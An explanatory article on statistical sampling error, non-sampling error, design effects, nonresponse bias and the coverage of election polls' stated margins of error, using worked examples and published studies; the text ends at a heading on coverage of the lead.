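# Why opinion polls disagree by more than their margins of error

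## What a margin of error says and what it assumes

An opinion poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small sample. Pollsters usually publish the estimate with a margin of error, such as "plus or minus 3.5 percentage points", which means the population's figure is probably within 3.5 points of the poll's. Polls of the same election, taken in the same week by reputable firms, often differ by more than their margins seem to allow, and the election result often falls outside the stated range. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because readers apply the margin to quantities it doesn't cover. The rest is real, and arises because polling in practice differs from the random draw that the margin's formula assumes.

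Ten imaginary polls of one race between candidates A and B will help distinguish these. Each poll has 800 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points.

### Where the 3.5 points come from

Suppose exactly half of all voters support A. A pollster picks 800 voters at random, with each voter equally likely to be chosen, and all 800 answer. Statisticians call this a simple random sample. If each supporter of A counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, A's share in the poll is the average of those 800 ones and zeros.

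If p is A's true share, a single score has a variance (its average squared distance from p) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a poll's figure and the true one, and for p = 0.5 and n = 800 it comes to 0.0177, or 1.77 points. Results from many such samples would pile up around p in the bell shape of the normal distribution, 95 percent of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin of error is therefore

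1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and 1.96 times 1.77 points is 3.5 points.

Pollsters don't know p in advance, so they use 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p) and gives one cautious margin for the whole poll. The true margin is smaller on lopsided questions. In *Sampling Error*, Langer (2008), then director of polling at ABC News, gives a margin of 3 points for 1,000 interviews when opinion splits evenly and 2 points when it splits 90 to 10. The political scientist Charles Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, approximates the margin for even splits as 1/√n, which gives 5 points for 400 respondents and 4 points for 625. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. The formula doesn't include population size, so a sample of 800 works about as well for a country as for a single state.

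The "95 percent" describes the procedure over many repetitions. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a pollster who fielded the same survey 100 times would expect about 95 of the results to fall within the margin of the true value. The other five would miss by chance, and nothing in the data would identify them. Pew applied this to the 590 national polls of the 2012 contest between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney that one website listed. Even if nothing else had gone wrong, about 30 should have missed by more than their margins. For the ten imaginary polls, the chance that all ten lie within 3.5 points of the truth is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. In about two races out of five, at least one of ten faultless polls will miss by more than its margin.

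### Leads, and gaps between polls

Most election stories are about A's lead, and the stated margin does not apply to a lead. If chance gives a sample too many supporters of A, it usually gives too few of B, and both mistakes push the lead the same way. With only two candidates and nobody undecided, the margin for the lead is exactly twice the margin for a share: 6.9 points for a poll of 800. Franklin's general formula, with p₁ and p₂ for the two shares, is

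1.96 × √(((p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

If A has 48 percent and B has 44, with the rest undecided, the margin of error on A's 4-point lead is 6.6 points. A could be ahead by as much as 10.6 points, or B could be ahead by as much as 2.6.

Doubling the margin of error overstates the uncertainty in a lead when the field is crowded. Franklin uses the example of a 2007 poll of 735 North Carolina Republicans that had Rudy Giuliani at 31 percent and Newt Gingrich at 25. Doubling the margin gives 7.2 points, which makes the six-point lead look like noise. The formula for the margin of error on a lead gives 5.4 points, and the lead is larger than that.

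The pollster Mark Blumenthal thought this confusion explained much of the alarm about polls in the 2004 presidential race. That September, on his blog, Mystery Pollster, he repeated a list of seven recent headlines about conflicting polls from *National Journal*'s Hotline, a political news briefing, and complained that the stories missed the most basic source of the divergence, sampling error in the lead. He then misread a columnist who had correctly doubled the margin, made an arithmetic error in his own example, and posted a correction of both mistakes. Reporting the margin for the lead can also cause confusion. Franklin told Undark for *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* that when he did so in his first press release for the Marquette Law School Poll in 2012, *The Washington Post* described his results as having an unusually large margin of error.

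The random errors in two separate polls are independent, so their variances add. The margin of error for the difference between two equally precise polls is therefore √2, or about 1.41, times the margin for either one. For two polls of 800 people, that is 4.9 points. If one firm has A at 46 percent and another has A at 50, chance alone could explain the gap.

Trained researchers get this wrong too. *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) describes an internet study of researchers who had published in leading psychology, neuroscience and medical journals. They saw an average with its 95 percent interval and marked where ten repeat results might plausibly fall. Most seemed to believe that about 95 percent of repeats would land inside the original interval. The correct figure is 83.4 percent, because the interval and the repeat both vary. By the same calculation, two faultless polls of 800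 people will differ by more than 3.5 points about one time in six.

A comparison of two leads needs both corrections, which multiply to about 2.8.

| Quantity, for polls of 800 with nearly everyone choosing A or B | Multiple of the stated margin | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| A's share in one poll | 1 | 3.5 |
| Difference in A's share between two polls | 1.41 | 4.9 |
| A's lead in one poll | 2 | 6.9 |
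| Difference in A's lead between two polls | 2.83 | 9.8 |

If one poll has A ahead by 6 and another has B ahead by 3, chance could explain the apparent contradiction, since it alone produces a gap at least that wide in about one pair of polls in fourteen. That figure applies to a pair chosen beforehand, but a journalist with ten polls will probably quote the two furthest apart. Among ten perfect polls of 800 people, the highest and lowest figures for A differ by 5.4 points on average, so the leads differ by nearly 11 points. Disagreement between real polls needs further explanation only if they scatter more widely than that.

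### The conditions behind the formula

Everything so far describes names drawn from a hat. The arithmetic carries over to ten real polls only under these conditions:

- There is one fixed population, so that all the firms are after the same target quantity, meaning the population figure that a poll sets out to estimate. A firm that samples registered voters and a firm that samples likely voters can report different numbers and both be right.
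- There is one fixed question, which every firm puts in the same words.
- Each firm selects its respondents at random.
- Everyone selected answers, and answers truthfully.
- Opinion does not move between the first interview and the last.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) write that political polling has treated much the same conditions as its ideal since the mid-1900s. They judge that pollsters essentially never meet these conditions.

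The least realistic condition is that everyone answers. Dominitz and Manski report that for a national poll in the summer of 2024, *The New York Times* and Siena College placed more than 190,000 calls to more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 respondents, about 1.4 percent of the people called. The stated margin was 2.8 points. The formula gives 2.5 for that many people, and the difference is presumably an allowance for weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on features such as age and education. Weighting makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect, and many firms leave it out of their margins. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues found in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* that most reported margins came straight from the formula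 for simple random sampling, and that for some leading polls the standard error should be about 30 percent larger. Even a margin that includes the design effect does not account for the possibility that the 98.6 percent who did not respond think differently from those who did.

Pollsters disagree about who may quote a margin of error. In *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reserves it for probability samples, in which everyone has a known and non-zero chance of selection, and excludes online polls of people who signed themselves up. Langer likewise objected in 2009 to computing a sampling error for convenience samples. A statistician replied, in Good Authority's *Straight talk about polling*, that there was no theoretical justification for computing one with 90 percent nonresponse either. That argument has become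 stronger as response rates have fallen. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, puts Pew's telephone response rate at 36 percent in 1997 and 6 percent in 2018, and cites current estimates of 1.6 to 3.4 percent for even the most rigorous probability surveys. At those rates, calling people at random does little to make the respondents a random sample.

### The errors outside the margin

Sampling error is the part of a poll's error that comes from chance in who is selected. All other error is non-sampling error, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues divide into types.

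Frame error, which many pollsters call coverage error, occurs when the list or method used to find respondents leaves out part of the population, as a telephone poll leaves out people without telephones. Nonresponse error occurs when the people who decline hold different views from the people who answer. For instance, supporters of a trailing candidate may lose interest in talking to pollsters. Measurement error comes from the survey itself, through the wording or order of the questions or the presence of an interviewer. Specification error occurs when a respondent takes a question to mean something the pollster didn't intend.

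Elections add turnout error. The relevant population is the people who will vote, but nobody has a list of them in advance, so pollsters use a likely-voter model, a rule for deciding which respondents will vote or how likely each is to vote. Opinion can also shift after the last interview, though Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found little difference in average error between polls taken a month before an election and polls taken a week before.

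A pollster can compute sampling error from the sample size but cannot detect the other errors from a single poll's data, which is why AAPOR holds that no measurable overall margin of error exists. Pollsters can measure total error, the gap between a poll's figure and the true one, only by comparing the poll with an outside check such as an election result. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that total error is about twice what most reported margins imply.

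### Scatter and distance from the truth

Suppose the ten polls have A at 48, 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52 and 52 percent. The highest and lowest differ by only 4 points, and the polls' scatter around their average of 50 is slightly less than simple random sampling predicts. If A then gets 44 percent of the vote, all ten polls have overestimated A by more than their margins of error. Pooling them makes the margin more misleading, because 8,000 respondents reduce it to 1.1 points while the average is still 6 points too high.

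Those 6 points are almost entirely shared error, which is common to all polls of a race and is not removed by averaging them. It could arise if A's supporters answered every firm's calls more readily than B's supporters did, or if all ten firms misjudged turnout in the same way. An error peculiar to one firm, such as one caused by an odd question or an unusual list of telephone numbers, moves that firm's figure away from the others and adds to the scatter. Scatter beyond what simple random sampling predicts is called excess scatter.

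Morris discusses two primaries from the late summer of 2026 that come close to pure cases, one of scattered polls and the other of a wrong average. Chris Pappas won the Democratic Senate primary in New Hampshire by 32 points, after one poll had put him ahead by 13 and another by 56. The polls there varied widely but were good on average. In Wisconsin, the final polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, and she lost by about 1. Someone who judged the polls only by how well they agreed would have worried about New Hampshire, where the average was good.

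### Model misspecification

Model misspecification means using a statistical model whose assumptions do not describe how the data arose. The formula for the margin of error relies on a model in which respondents are chosen at random, like names drawn from a hat. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, lists misspecification, along with coverage, nonresponse and measurement error, among the problems that a conventional margin of error assumes are absent.

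A false assumption does not always ruin an estimate. An article in *Survey Methodology*, *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, argues that the validity of an inference from a model depends on the survey's design and on how, and how badly, the model is wrong.

*The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) works through one of the milder ways a model can be wrong, in which the data vary more than the model allows. An estimate of the average still centres on the true value, but the interval around it is too narrow and misses that value more often than its stated confidence level implies. Polls with excess scatter around a correct average, as in New Hampshire, fit this description.

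Other false assumptions shift the centre of the interval. Nachman and Thaler show that the interval then keeps narrowing towards zero width around the wrong value as data accumulate. If each of the ten firms had interviewed 80,000 people instead of 800, and A's supporters had still been more willing to answer, each would have reported A's support as very near 50 percent, plus or minus 0.35 points, when A was going to get 44 percent.

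## A model in which each poll has its own error

Excess scatter and shared error both fit into one equation. Let p be candidate A's true share of the vote and yᵢ the share that poll i gives A. Then

yᵢ = p + b + dᵢ + eᵢ

The term b is the shared error, which is the same for every poll of the race. The term dᵢ is poll i's own deviation, which comes from how the pollster found respondents, weighted them, guessed who would vote and worded the question. The term eᵢ is sampling error. Because b includes any error common to all the polls, the deviations average zero across the polls that firms could have conducted of the race. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues use a model with nearly the same structure, with a bias common to a race's polls and a variance equal to the simple random sampling term plus an extra amount.

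The same cause can contribute to both b and dᵢ. If A's supporters answer every firm's calls more readily than B's do, all the polls overstate A, and that error is part of b. If one firm then removes half of the error by weighting its respondents by how they voted last time, its poll differs from the others, and that difference is its dᵢ. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) notes that pollsters tend to have trouble reaching the same groups of people. Their errors are therefore correlated.

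### How large the errors are together

If b, dᵢ and eᵢ are independent of one another, their variances add. Treat b as varying from race to race around an average of zero. Then

variance of a poll's total error = var(b) + var(d) + p(1 − p)/n

Within a single race b is a constant, which shifts every poll equally and does not spread them out. The scatter between polls therefore has one term fewer:

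variance of scatter = var(d) + p(1 − p)/n

Averaging k polls divides the variance of the dᵢ and eᵢ parts by k and leaves b alone:

variance of the average's error = var(b) + (var(d) + p(1 − p)/n)/k

For polls of 800 people, sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.77 points. Suppose that dᵢ has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and b has a standard deviation of 2 points, which are about the sizes that studies of American state races suggest. The three variances are then 3.1, 2.25 and 4.

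| Quantity | Terms that contribute | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of one poll | eᵢ | 1.77 |
| Scatter between polls | dᵢ and eᵢ | 2.3 |
| Total error of one poll | b, dᵢ and eᵢ | 3.1 |
| Error of ten pooled polls if sampling were the only problem | eᵢ | 0.56 |
| Total error of the average of ten polls | b, dᵢ and eᵢ | 2.1 |

A stated margin of 3.5 points is only 1.13 standard deviations of total error, so the interval contains the truth about 74 percent of the time. A 95 percent margin would be 6 points. Averaging ten polls cuts the error from 3.1 points to 2.1, whereas sampling error alone would fall from 1.77 to 0.56. Treating the ten polls as one sample of 8,000 would give a margin of 1.1 points, and that interval would contain the truth about 39 percent of the time. Adding a hundred more polls would not help much, because the error of the average cannot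 fall below the 2 points that come from b.

The 74 percent is an average over races, and the share varies widely among them. About 86 percent of the intervals contain the truth in a race where b is zero, but only 41 percent do where b is 4 points. Misses therefore cluster by race, with most polls wrong in some races and few wrong in others.

### What the polls show before anyone counts the votes

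Subtract one poll of a race from another and both p and b drop out:

yᵢ − yⱼ = (dᵢ − dⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

So the gaps between polls depend on the deviations and the sampling errors, and they give no information about b. The average of the polls can't be used to find b either, because it estimates p + b, and only an outside figure, normally the election result, can separate p from b.

Bias distorts trends less than levels. If one firm polls twice with the same methods, and neither b nor its own deviation has changed, the difference between its two figures is the change in opinion plus sampling error from both polls. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that b cancels out of a trend if it is constant. But if one side's supporters become more willing to answer during the campaign, b changes and the polls record a swing that did not happen.

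The size of the deviations, by contrast, is something that polls can reveal on their own. The variance of the scatter minus the variance that sampling explains is an estimate of var(d). Before taking that estimate seriously, one should check whether the scatter is larger than chance would produce. Meta-analysts, who combine the results of separate studies, face the same problem and commonly use a statistic called Cochran's Q:

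Q = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²/sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the standard error of poll i and ȳ is the average of the polls, weighted toward the more precise ones. If k polls differ only because of sampling error, Q follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, as *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* explains. This is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal variables, and its average is k − 1. For ten polls, Q should be around 9 and exceed 16.9 only one time in twenty.

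The ten imaginary polls that ranged from 48 to 52 percent for A give a Q of 6.4, which chance alone could easily produce. Q would be 6.4 whether A went on to win 50 percent of the vote or 44. If the ten polls were instead at 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 percent, Q would be 19.2, which is more than chance should produce.

The test often misses real excess scatter. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they account for 42 percent of the variance between polls, which is 1.72 times what sampling predicts. Q then averages about 15.5, still below the threshold of 16.9. Ten such polls have about a 36 percent chance of producing a Q above the threshold, and it would take about forty polls to raise that chance to 80 percent. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* notes that researchers typically use a looser threshold of one in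 ten, but calls the test grossly underpowered when there are very few studies. With that looser threshold, ten polls would detect the excess about half the time. A result below the threshold is thus weak evidence that firms' methods make no difference.

### Unequal weights

The test also depends on having the right sᵢ, and the standard formula gives too small a value for a weighted poll. Suppose half of a poll's 800 respondents have university degrees but only a quarter of voters do. The pollster gives each graduate a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1.5. This corrects the balance of the sample, but the non-graduates, who are half of the respondents, now carry three quarters of the weight, so chance differences in which of them were sampled affect the result more.

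The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out a simple approximation for the cost. The variance of a weighted share is p(1 − p) multiplied by Σw²/(Σw)², where w stands for the weights. Dividing that by the unweighted variance, p(1 − p)/n, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + CV²

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, or their standard deviation divided by their average. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives an effective sample size, which goes into the usual margin-of-error formula, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) describes for election polls. In the example, the weights average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the design effect is 1.25, the effective sample size is 640 and the margin is 3.9 points instead of 3.5.

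Heavier weighting increases sampling error further. Raising the standard error by 30 percent, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend for some leading polls, corresponds to a design effect of 1.69 and an effective sample of about 470 out of 800. The sampling error then has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the same scatter that lightly weighted polls with deviations of 1.5 points would have. An analyst who uses the simple formula to calculate Q can therefore mistake the effect of weights for a difference between firms. Pollsters do not always provide the information needed to avoid this mistake, although Pew Research Center notes that members of AAPOR's Transparency Initiative must disclose whether their margins allow for the design effect.

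Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, write that Kish's formula works well when the characteristic used for weighting has little to do with the answers. Past vote, however, is closely related to present vote, and weighting by it can make a poll's figure less variable. Little and Vartivarian also stress that the formula measures variance, while the purpose of weighting is to reduce bias. A poll can therefore have a small design effect and a large b.

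### Why more interviews do not remove nonresponse error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact expression for the error that comes from who answers. Each of the N people in the population has a response indicator R, which is 1 if the person answers and 0 otherwise, and a second indicator G, which is 1 if the person supports A and 0 otherwise. An unweighted poll's figure is the population average of R × G divided by the average of R. The error is this figure minus p, the average of G, and it equals the covariance of R and G divided by the average of R.

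The average of R is f = n/N, the fraction of the population that answers, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing the covariance as a correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of G, about 0.5 in a close race. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the poll and supporting A. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as people report their views truthfully.

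Chance leaves some correlation even in a simple random sample, where the typical size of ρ is 1/√(N − 1). Substituting that value into the identity cancels N and gives the familiar standard error, which shrinks as n grows. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, random selection would keep ρ near 0.00008. But ρ can be larger when people decide for themselves whether to answer and that decision is even slightly related to their politics.

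For a yes-or-no question, Meng's expression for ρ turns the identity into a form that is easier to read:

error = (r₁ − r₀) × p(1 − p)/f

Here r₁ is the response rate among A's supporters and r₀ is the rate among everyone else. If the pollster makes ten times as many calls, r₁, r₀ and f all rise about tenfold, so the larger sample does not change the error.

Meng's example is the 2016 presidential election. He guessed, very roughly, that all the polls of the campaign's last weeks had together reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. After the election he used raw interviews from a large academic survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, to estimate ρ for Donald Trump's support at about −0.005. In a tied race, that would correspond to a response rate of 0.95 percent among Trump's supporters and 1.05 percent among everyone else, and the pooled polls would have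 had Trump at 47.5 percent. An error of 2.5 points is typical of a simple random sample of 400 people, so Meng puts the effective sample size of the 2.3 million answers at 400. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points for 2.3 million people and 5 points for 400.

The figure of 400 illustrates a mechanism and is not a measurement of the 2016 polls. It depends on a guess about how many people the polls reached, and it treats the interviews as unweighted, though polling firms weight theirs before publishing. It is also sensitive to Meng's assumptions. In his own variations, the effective sample size is 40,000 if the gap between the response rates is ten times smaller, and 1,156 if the population is actual voters. Even 40,000 is 98 percent below the number of interviews.

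The same bias is less likely to push the truth outside a small poll's stated interval. Meng summarizes this as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A bias of 2.5 points is 1.4 standard errors for a poll of 800, whose interval would still contain the truth about 71 percent of the time. For the 2.3 million, it is about 76 standard errors, and the interval would almost never contain the truth.

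The pattern returned in 2024. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation with 60,000 respondents to the same academic survey, whose makers had matched them to the adult population. He ignored the survey's weights because they were based partly on the election result. In every state, the effective sample size for Trump's share was between 12 and 22. It was 19 in Texas, which had 4,222 respondents, and 17 in Wyoming, which had 88. These numbers exaggerate the problem because they compare a sample of adults, many of whom did not vote, with the electorate. Adjusting for turnout moved the correlation from −0.0044 to −0.0030, so about a third of the apparent defect came from the mismatch between adults and voters. *Big data, big problems* (2021) points out that a correlation worked out backwards from a survey's total error includes misreporting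 by respondents as well as the effect of who responded.

Meng's effective sample size differs from Kish's, though they share a name. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), Kish's accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights, and Meng's also accounts for the bias that remains. Meng extended his identity to weighted polls, where ρ becomes the correlation between support for A and each person's final weight, with non-respondents given a weight of zero. The formula also gains a factor that, for small samples of large populations, is the square root of Kish's design effect. Weighting therefore helps when it reduces the correlation by a larger factor than it increases the rest of the formula.

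Weighting does not always reduce the correlation. Morris gives an example from Peter Enns and Joey Marshall of the polling firm Verasight. If a poll has too few people without much education, and those who did answer are unusually interested in politics, weighting them up gives more influence to people who do not represent their group. He also describes the 2020 American National Election Study, an academic survey with a response rate of 36.7 percent, far above that of any media poll. Its weighted estimate had Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points, but he won by 4.5. Even after adjusting for demographic and geographic differences, the study's investigators found that Trump's supporters had been less likely to take part.

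### The argument that polls do not measure one quantity

Critics of the margin of error sometimes say that polls of a race disagree because they do not measure one quantity. With the model in hand, the claim can be laid out in steps:

1. A poll's margin of error describes how far its figure is likely to be from the figure that the same procedure would give with an unlimited number of respondents. Call that second figure the procedure's limit. In the model it is p + b + dᵢ.
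2. Different firms use different procedures.
3. Different procedures usually have different limits, even for the same population in the same week.
4. The gap between two polls therefore consists of sampling error plus the gap between two limits, and neither firm's margin includes the latter.

So two polls can disagree by more than chance allows even though each margin is correct for its own procedure. This conclusion depends most on the third step. Firms' methods certainly differ, but in principle the differences might not affect the results. Evidence that they do comes from cases where the interviews are identical and only the processing varies. In *Trump +1 in Florida*, Gelman (2016) estimated that a candidate's share varied across five analyses of the same interviews with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Morris moved the lead in his own polls by two points by switching between equally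 defensible party targets.

The argument explains excess scatter well, but it does not explain why polls miss the result, although people often use it that way. If all ten firms used the same procedure, the second step would be false and the polls would scatter exactly as sampling theory predicts, but every one of them could still be 6 points too high. Polls miss together when their limits are far from p, which can happen even when the limits are identical.

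The phrase "one quantity" is also ambiguous. It can mean what a firm is trying to measure or what its procedure would arrive at. If A has the support of 50 percent of all adults but only 47 percent of those who will vote, a perfect poll of adults and a perfect poll of voters would differ by 3 points with no error in either. Polls that offer two candidates and polls that offer four also have different target quantities. The solution is to label these quantities properly and not compare them.

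Now suppose two firms both want to measure the share among people who will vote, but one has a likely-voter model that includes too many people who stay at home. Its figure is 50 and the other's is 47. The published numbers are the same as before, but this time one firm has made an error about a shared target. If both firms had done their work perfectly, this gap would disappear, whereas a gap caused by different targets would remain. *Bias and excess variance in election polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2024) gives differences in the populations that pollsters' methods target as a possible source of excess variance. Errors about a shared target can also produce it, so excess variance alone doesn't show which case is present.

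### Objections

Election polls taken shortly before the vote and reported as figures for likely voters do have the same target, since everybody judges them by the same result. If a firm's final poll has A at 50 and A gets 44, the firm can't excuse the miss by saying that it measured something else.

Pollsters traditionally reply that a poll measures opinion on the day and doesn't predict anything. Walsh, Dolfin and DiNardo (2009), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Pre-Election Polling*, answer that nobody can observe opinion on the day, so no evidence could count against the claim. They quote the survey researcher Irving Crespi, who argued in 1988 that if polls taken just before an election cannot approximate its result, there is little reason to trust polls about anything else. The pollsters' reply is stronger for a poll taken in June, since people do change their minds by November.

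The complaint does not refute the argument about procedures, however, because firms that aim at the same number by different methods can still have different limits. Measurements in physics show a similar pattern, though nobody doubts that a single true value exists. *Enduring Values* (Youden 1972) lists fifteen measurements of the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, dating from 1895 to 1961. Each new value lay outside the range that the previous measurer had stated. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986) compared past measurements with later, better ones and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty. Measurements in physics can also share an error. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the available measurements of the speed of light into a recommended value of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The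 modern value is 299,792, so pooling had narrowed the interval around a figure that was about 16 kilometres per second too low.

A more technical objection is that dᵢ explains nothing, because it only names whatever scatter remains after subtracting sampling error. This is partly true. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues concede that bias and variance cannot be perfectly separated. A firm's persistent lean counts as bias if the analyst includes it in the model and as variance otherwise. Changes in opinion can also end up in dᵢ. Tierney and Volfovsky found that models that did not flexibly account for how preferences change over a campaign estimated two to three times as much excess variability as their own did.

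A deviation in a poll's procedure is more than a label, because it has consequences that researchers can look for. It doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If ten firms each interviewed 8,000 people instead of 800, scatter that came only from heavy weighting, with a design effect of 1.69, would fall from 2.3 points to about 0.7. Scatter that came partly from deviations of 1.5 points would fall only to 1.6. A deviation should also reappear when the same firm polls again with the same method, and it should change when an analyst processes the interviews in another way.

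Researchers can also split parts of the leftover error into separate terms. *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) examines a model of the 2016 presidential polls with terms for each pollster's house effect, the difference between registered and likely voters, partisan differences in response over time, and errors peculiar to each state. A good part of dᵢ thus has identifiable causes, but the model still needs a catch-all term for individual polls to cover the rest.

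### Polls as forecasts

Walsh and colleagues take a more radical view, that a pre-election poll is more like a forecast of next year's GDP than a random sample. A perfect random sample could supply people's choices, but the probability that each of them votes has to come from a model. An economist's forecast also depends on a model, and people don't expect to calculate its error from a sample size.

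They also point out that undecided voters can make a poll misleading. Suppose every voter is 51 percent likely to choose A, and each tells the pollster the candidate they are more likely to choose. The poll would show A at 100 percent, but A would get about 51 percent of the vote. They tested whether this matters in practice in the last weeks of the 2004 campaign. Half of the respondents answered the usual question, and the other half gave the percentage chance that they would vote for each candidate. John Kerry got 49.3 percent by the usual method and 50.4 percent by the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than three quarters of those who gave percentages were virtually certain of their choice, so wavering voters were not much of a problem for the polls, at least in that election.

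Their main evidence comes from comparing about 1,800 state polls from the 2000, 2004 and 2008 presidential elections with the results. They divided each poll's error by its standard error under simple random sampling. If the polls were random samples, these standardized errors would have a variance of 1. The variance was about 3 for all polls from June onwards, and for polls from the final two weeks it was 1.6 for the Republican share and 1.9 for the Democratic share. The imaginary polls of 800, with their assumed errors, would have a variance of 3.0. The fall towards election day suggests that part of the excess variance in the summer polls came from changes in opinion before the election.

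The national polls of 2000 illustrate shared error. Al Gore narrowly won the popular vote, yet only three of the forty-odd final polls had him level or ahead. Walsh and colleagues put the probability of such a lopsided result at less than one in 200 million if the polls were unbiased and independent. The polls were presumably both biased and correlated, and a modest b in George W. Bush's favour would easily explain the result.

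A more contentious claim is that pollsters mix their prior beliefs into their results. A firm that draws a strange-looking sample may adjust its figure towards what it expected, so that the published number is a weighted average of the two. Walsh and colleagues tested this by estimating how closely state polls followed the actual result and how closely they followed the previous election. If the polls reflected only sampling, the weights should be 1 and 0. For 2008 the weights were 0.51 on the actual result and 0.36 on the 2004 result. Adding two older elections to the calculation brought the weights to about 0.5 each, and they describe the polls as equal parts sample and prior information.

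That reading is not needed to explain the numbers. The same calculation for 2004 gives 0.89 and 0.03, close to what honest sampling would produce, and the 2000 figures fall in between. Many of the 2008 polls were also months old by election day. If a state's voters were closer to their 2004 preferences in July than in November, its polls would follow the 2004 result even if no pollster adjusted the figures.

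The claim that polls depend on models, however, doesn't rest on that calculation, and the dependence has grown since 2009. In the equation, modelling choices that all firms share contribute to b, and choices that differ between firms contribute to dᵢ. Morris describes polls as lying on a spectrum from pure design, where the pollster relies on careful sampling, to pure modelling, where the raw sample looks nothing like the population and the pollster relies on statistical adjustment. Even Pew, which spends heavily on recruiting a random panel, weights it on a dozen variables. Morris guesses that polls today are at least 50 or 60 percent modelling. He suggests getting a better figure from the *New York Times* and Siena interviews, by calculating how far they are from the result before weighting and how much of that error the weights remove.

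## How often election results fall inside the stated margin

Coverage is the share of polls' stated intervals that contain the election result. Coverage in this sense is unrelated to coverage error. If sampling were the only source of error, coverage would be 95 percent. With the errors assumed in the model above, it was 74 percent. For real polls, researchers have found coverage of about 60 to 77 percent, depending on which polls they include and whether they test a candidate's share or the lead.

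### Coverage of a candidate's share

Kotak and Moore tested the margins of error on candidates' vote shares in *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate* (*Behavioral Science & Policy*, 2022). They took 1,931 polls from RealClearPolitics, covering the four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020 and ten Iowa and New Hampshire primaries or caucuses in the same years. They left out later primaries because candidates often quit between the poll and the vote. Many polls asked about several candidates, so the sample contained 6,654 estimates of a candidate's share. The abstract refers to "more than 6,000 contests", but that number counts estimates. Where a poll reported no margin, Kotak and Moore computed one from the sample size.

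In the week before the election, about 60 percent of the polls' stated intervals contained the candidate's actual share, compared with about 40 percent a year before. For 95 percent of the intervals to contain it, the margins would have had to be twice as wide in the final week and 3.5 times as wide 70 weeks out. Polls from the 2020 cycle did no worse than those from earlier cycles, so the low success rate is not new.

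The 60 percent figure first circulated before the 2020 election. Laura Counts, of the Haas business school at the University of California, Berkeley, reported an earlier version of the study that covered 1,400 polls of 11 contests, the last of them in 2016. The published article adds the three contests of 2020 and more than 500 polls, but the 60 percent figure for the final week did not change.

That figure includes more than pollsters' mistakes, because some voters are still undecided when the pollster calls. Suppose 46 percent of voters support A, 46 percent support B, and the other 8 percent are undecided and later split evenly. A flawless poll would show A at 46 percent, but A would finish with 50, outside the 3.5-point margin for 800 interviews. Primaries have more undecided voters than general elections, and the leading candidates usually gain the most from them. Including minor candidates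 raises the share of results that fall inside the stated margin. A poll of 600 people has a stated margin of 4 points, but the true sampling margin for a candidate on 3 percent is only 1.4 points. The stated interval runs from below zero to 7 percent, so a candidate with that little support will probably finish inside it.

A poll that is too high for one candidate is usually too low for another, so the 6,654 estimates are not independent. In their supplement, Kotak and Moore therefore repeated the analysis in two ways with one score per poll, and got similar results. They also found no significant difference between primaries and general elections (p = 0.11), but this is weak evidence that the two are alike.

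The public seems to discount polls already. In a second study, Kotak and Moore showed 217 Americans a poll with a candidate at 49 percent, plus or minus 3, and asked how sure they were that the result would agree with it. The average answer was about 60 percent, well below the 95 percent a pollster would quote. That was still too high, because the participants read about polls taken one day, three months or one year before an election, and the historical hit rate for those three averaged about 50 percent. Participants who were shown the historical hit rate were still overconfident.

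### Coverage of the lead

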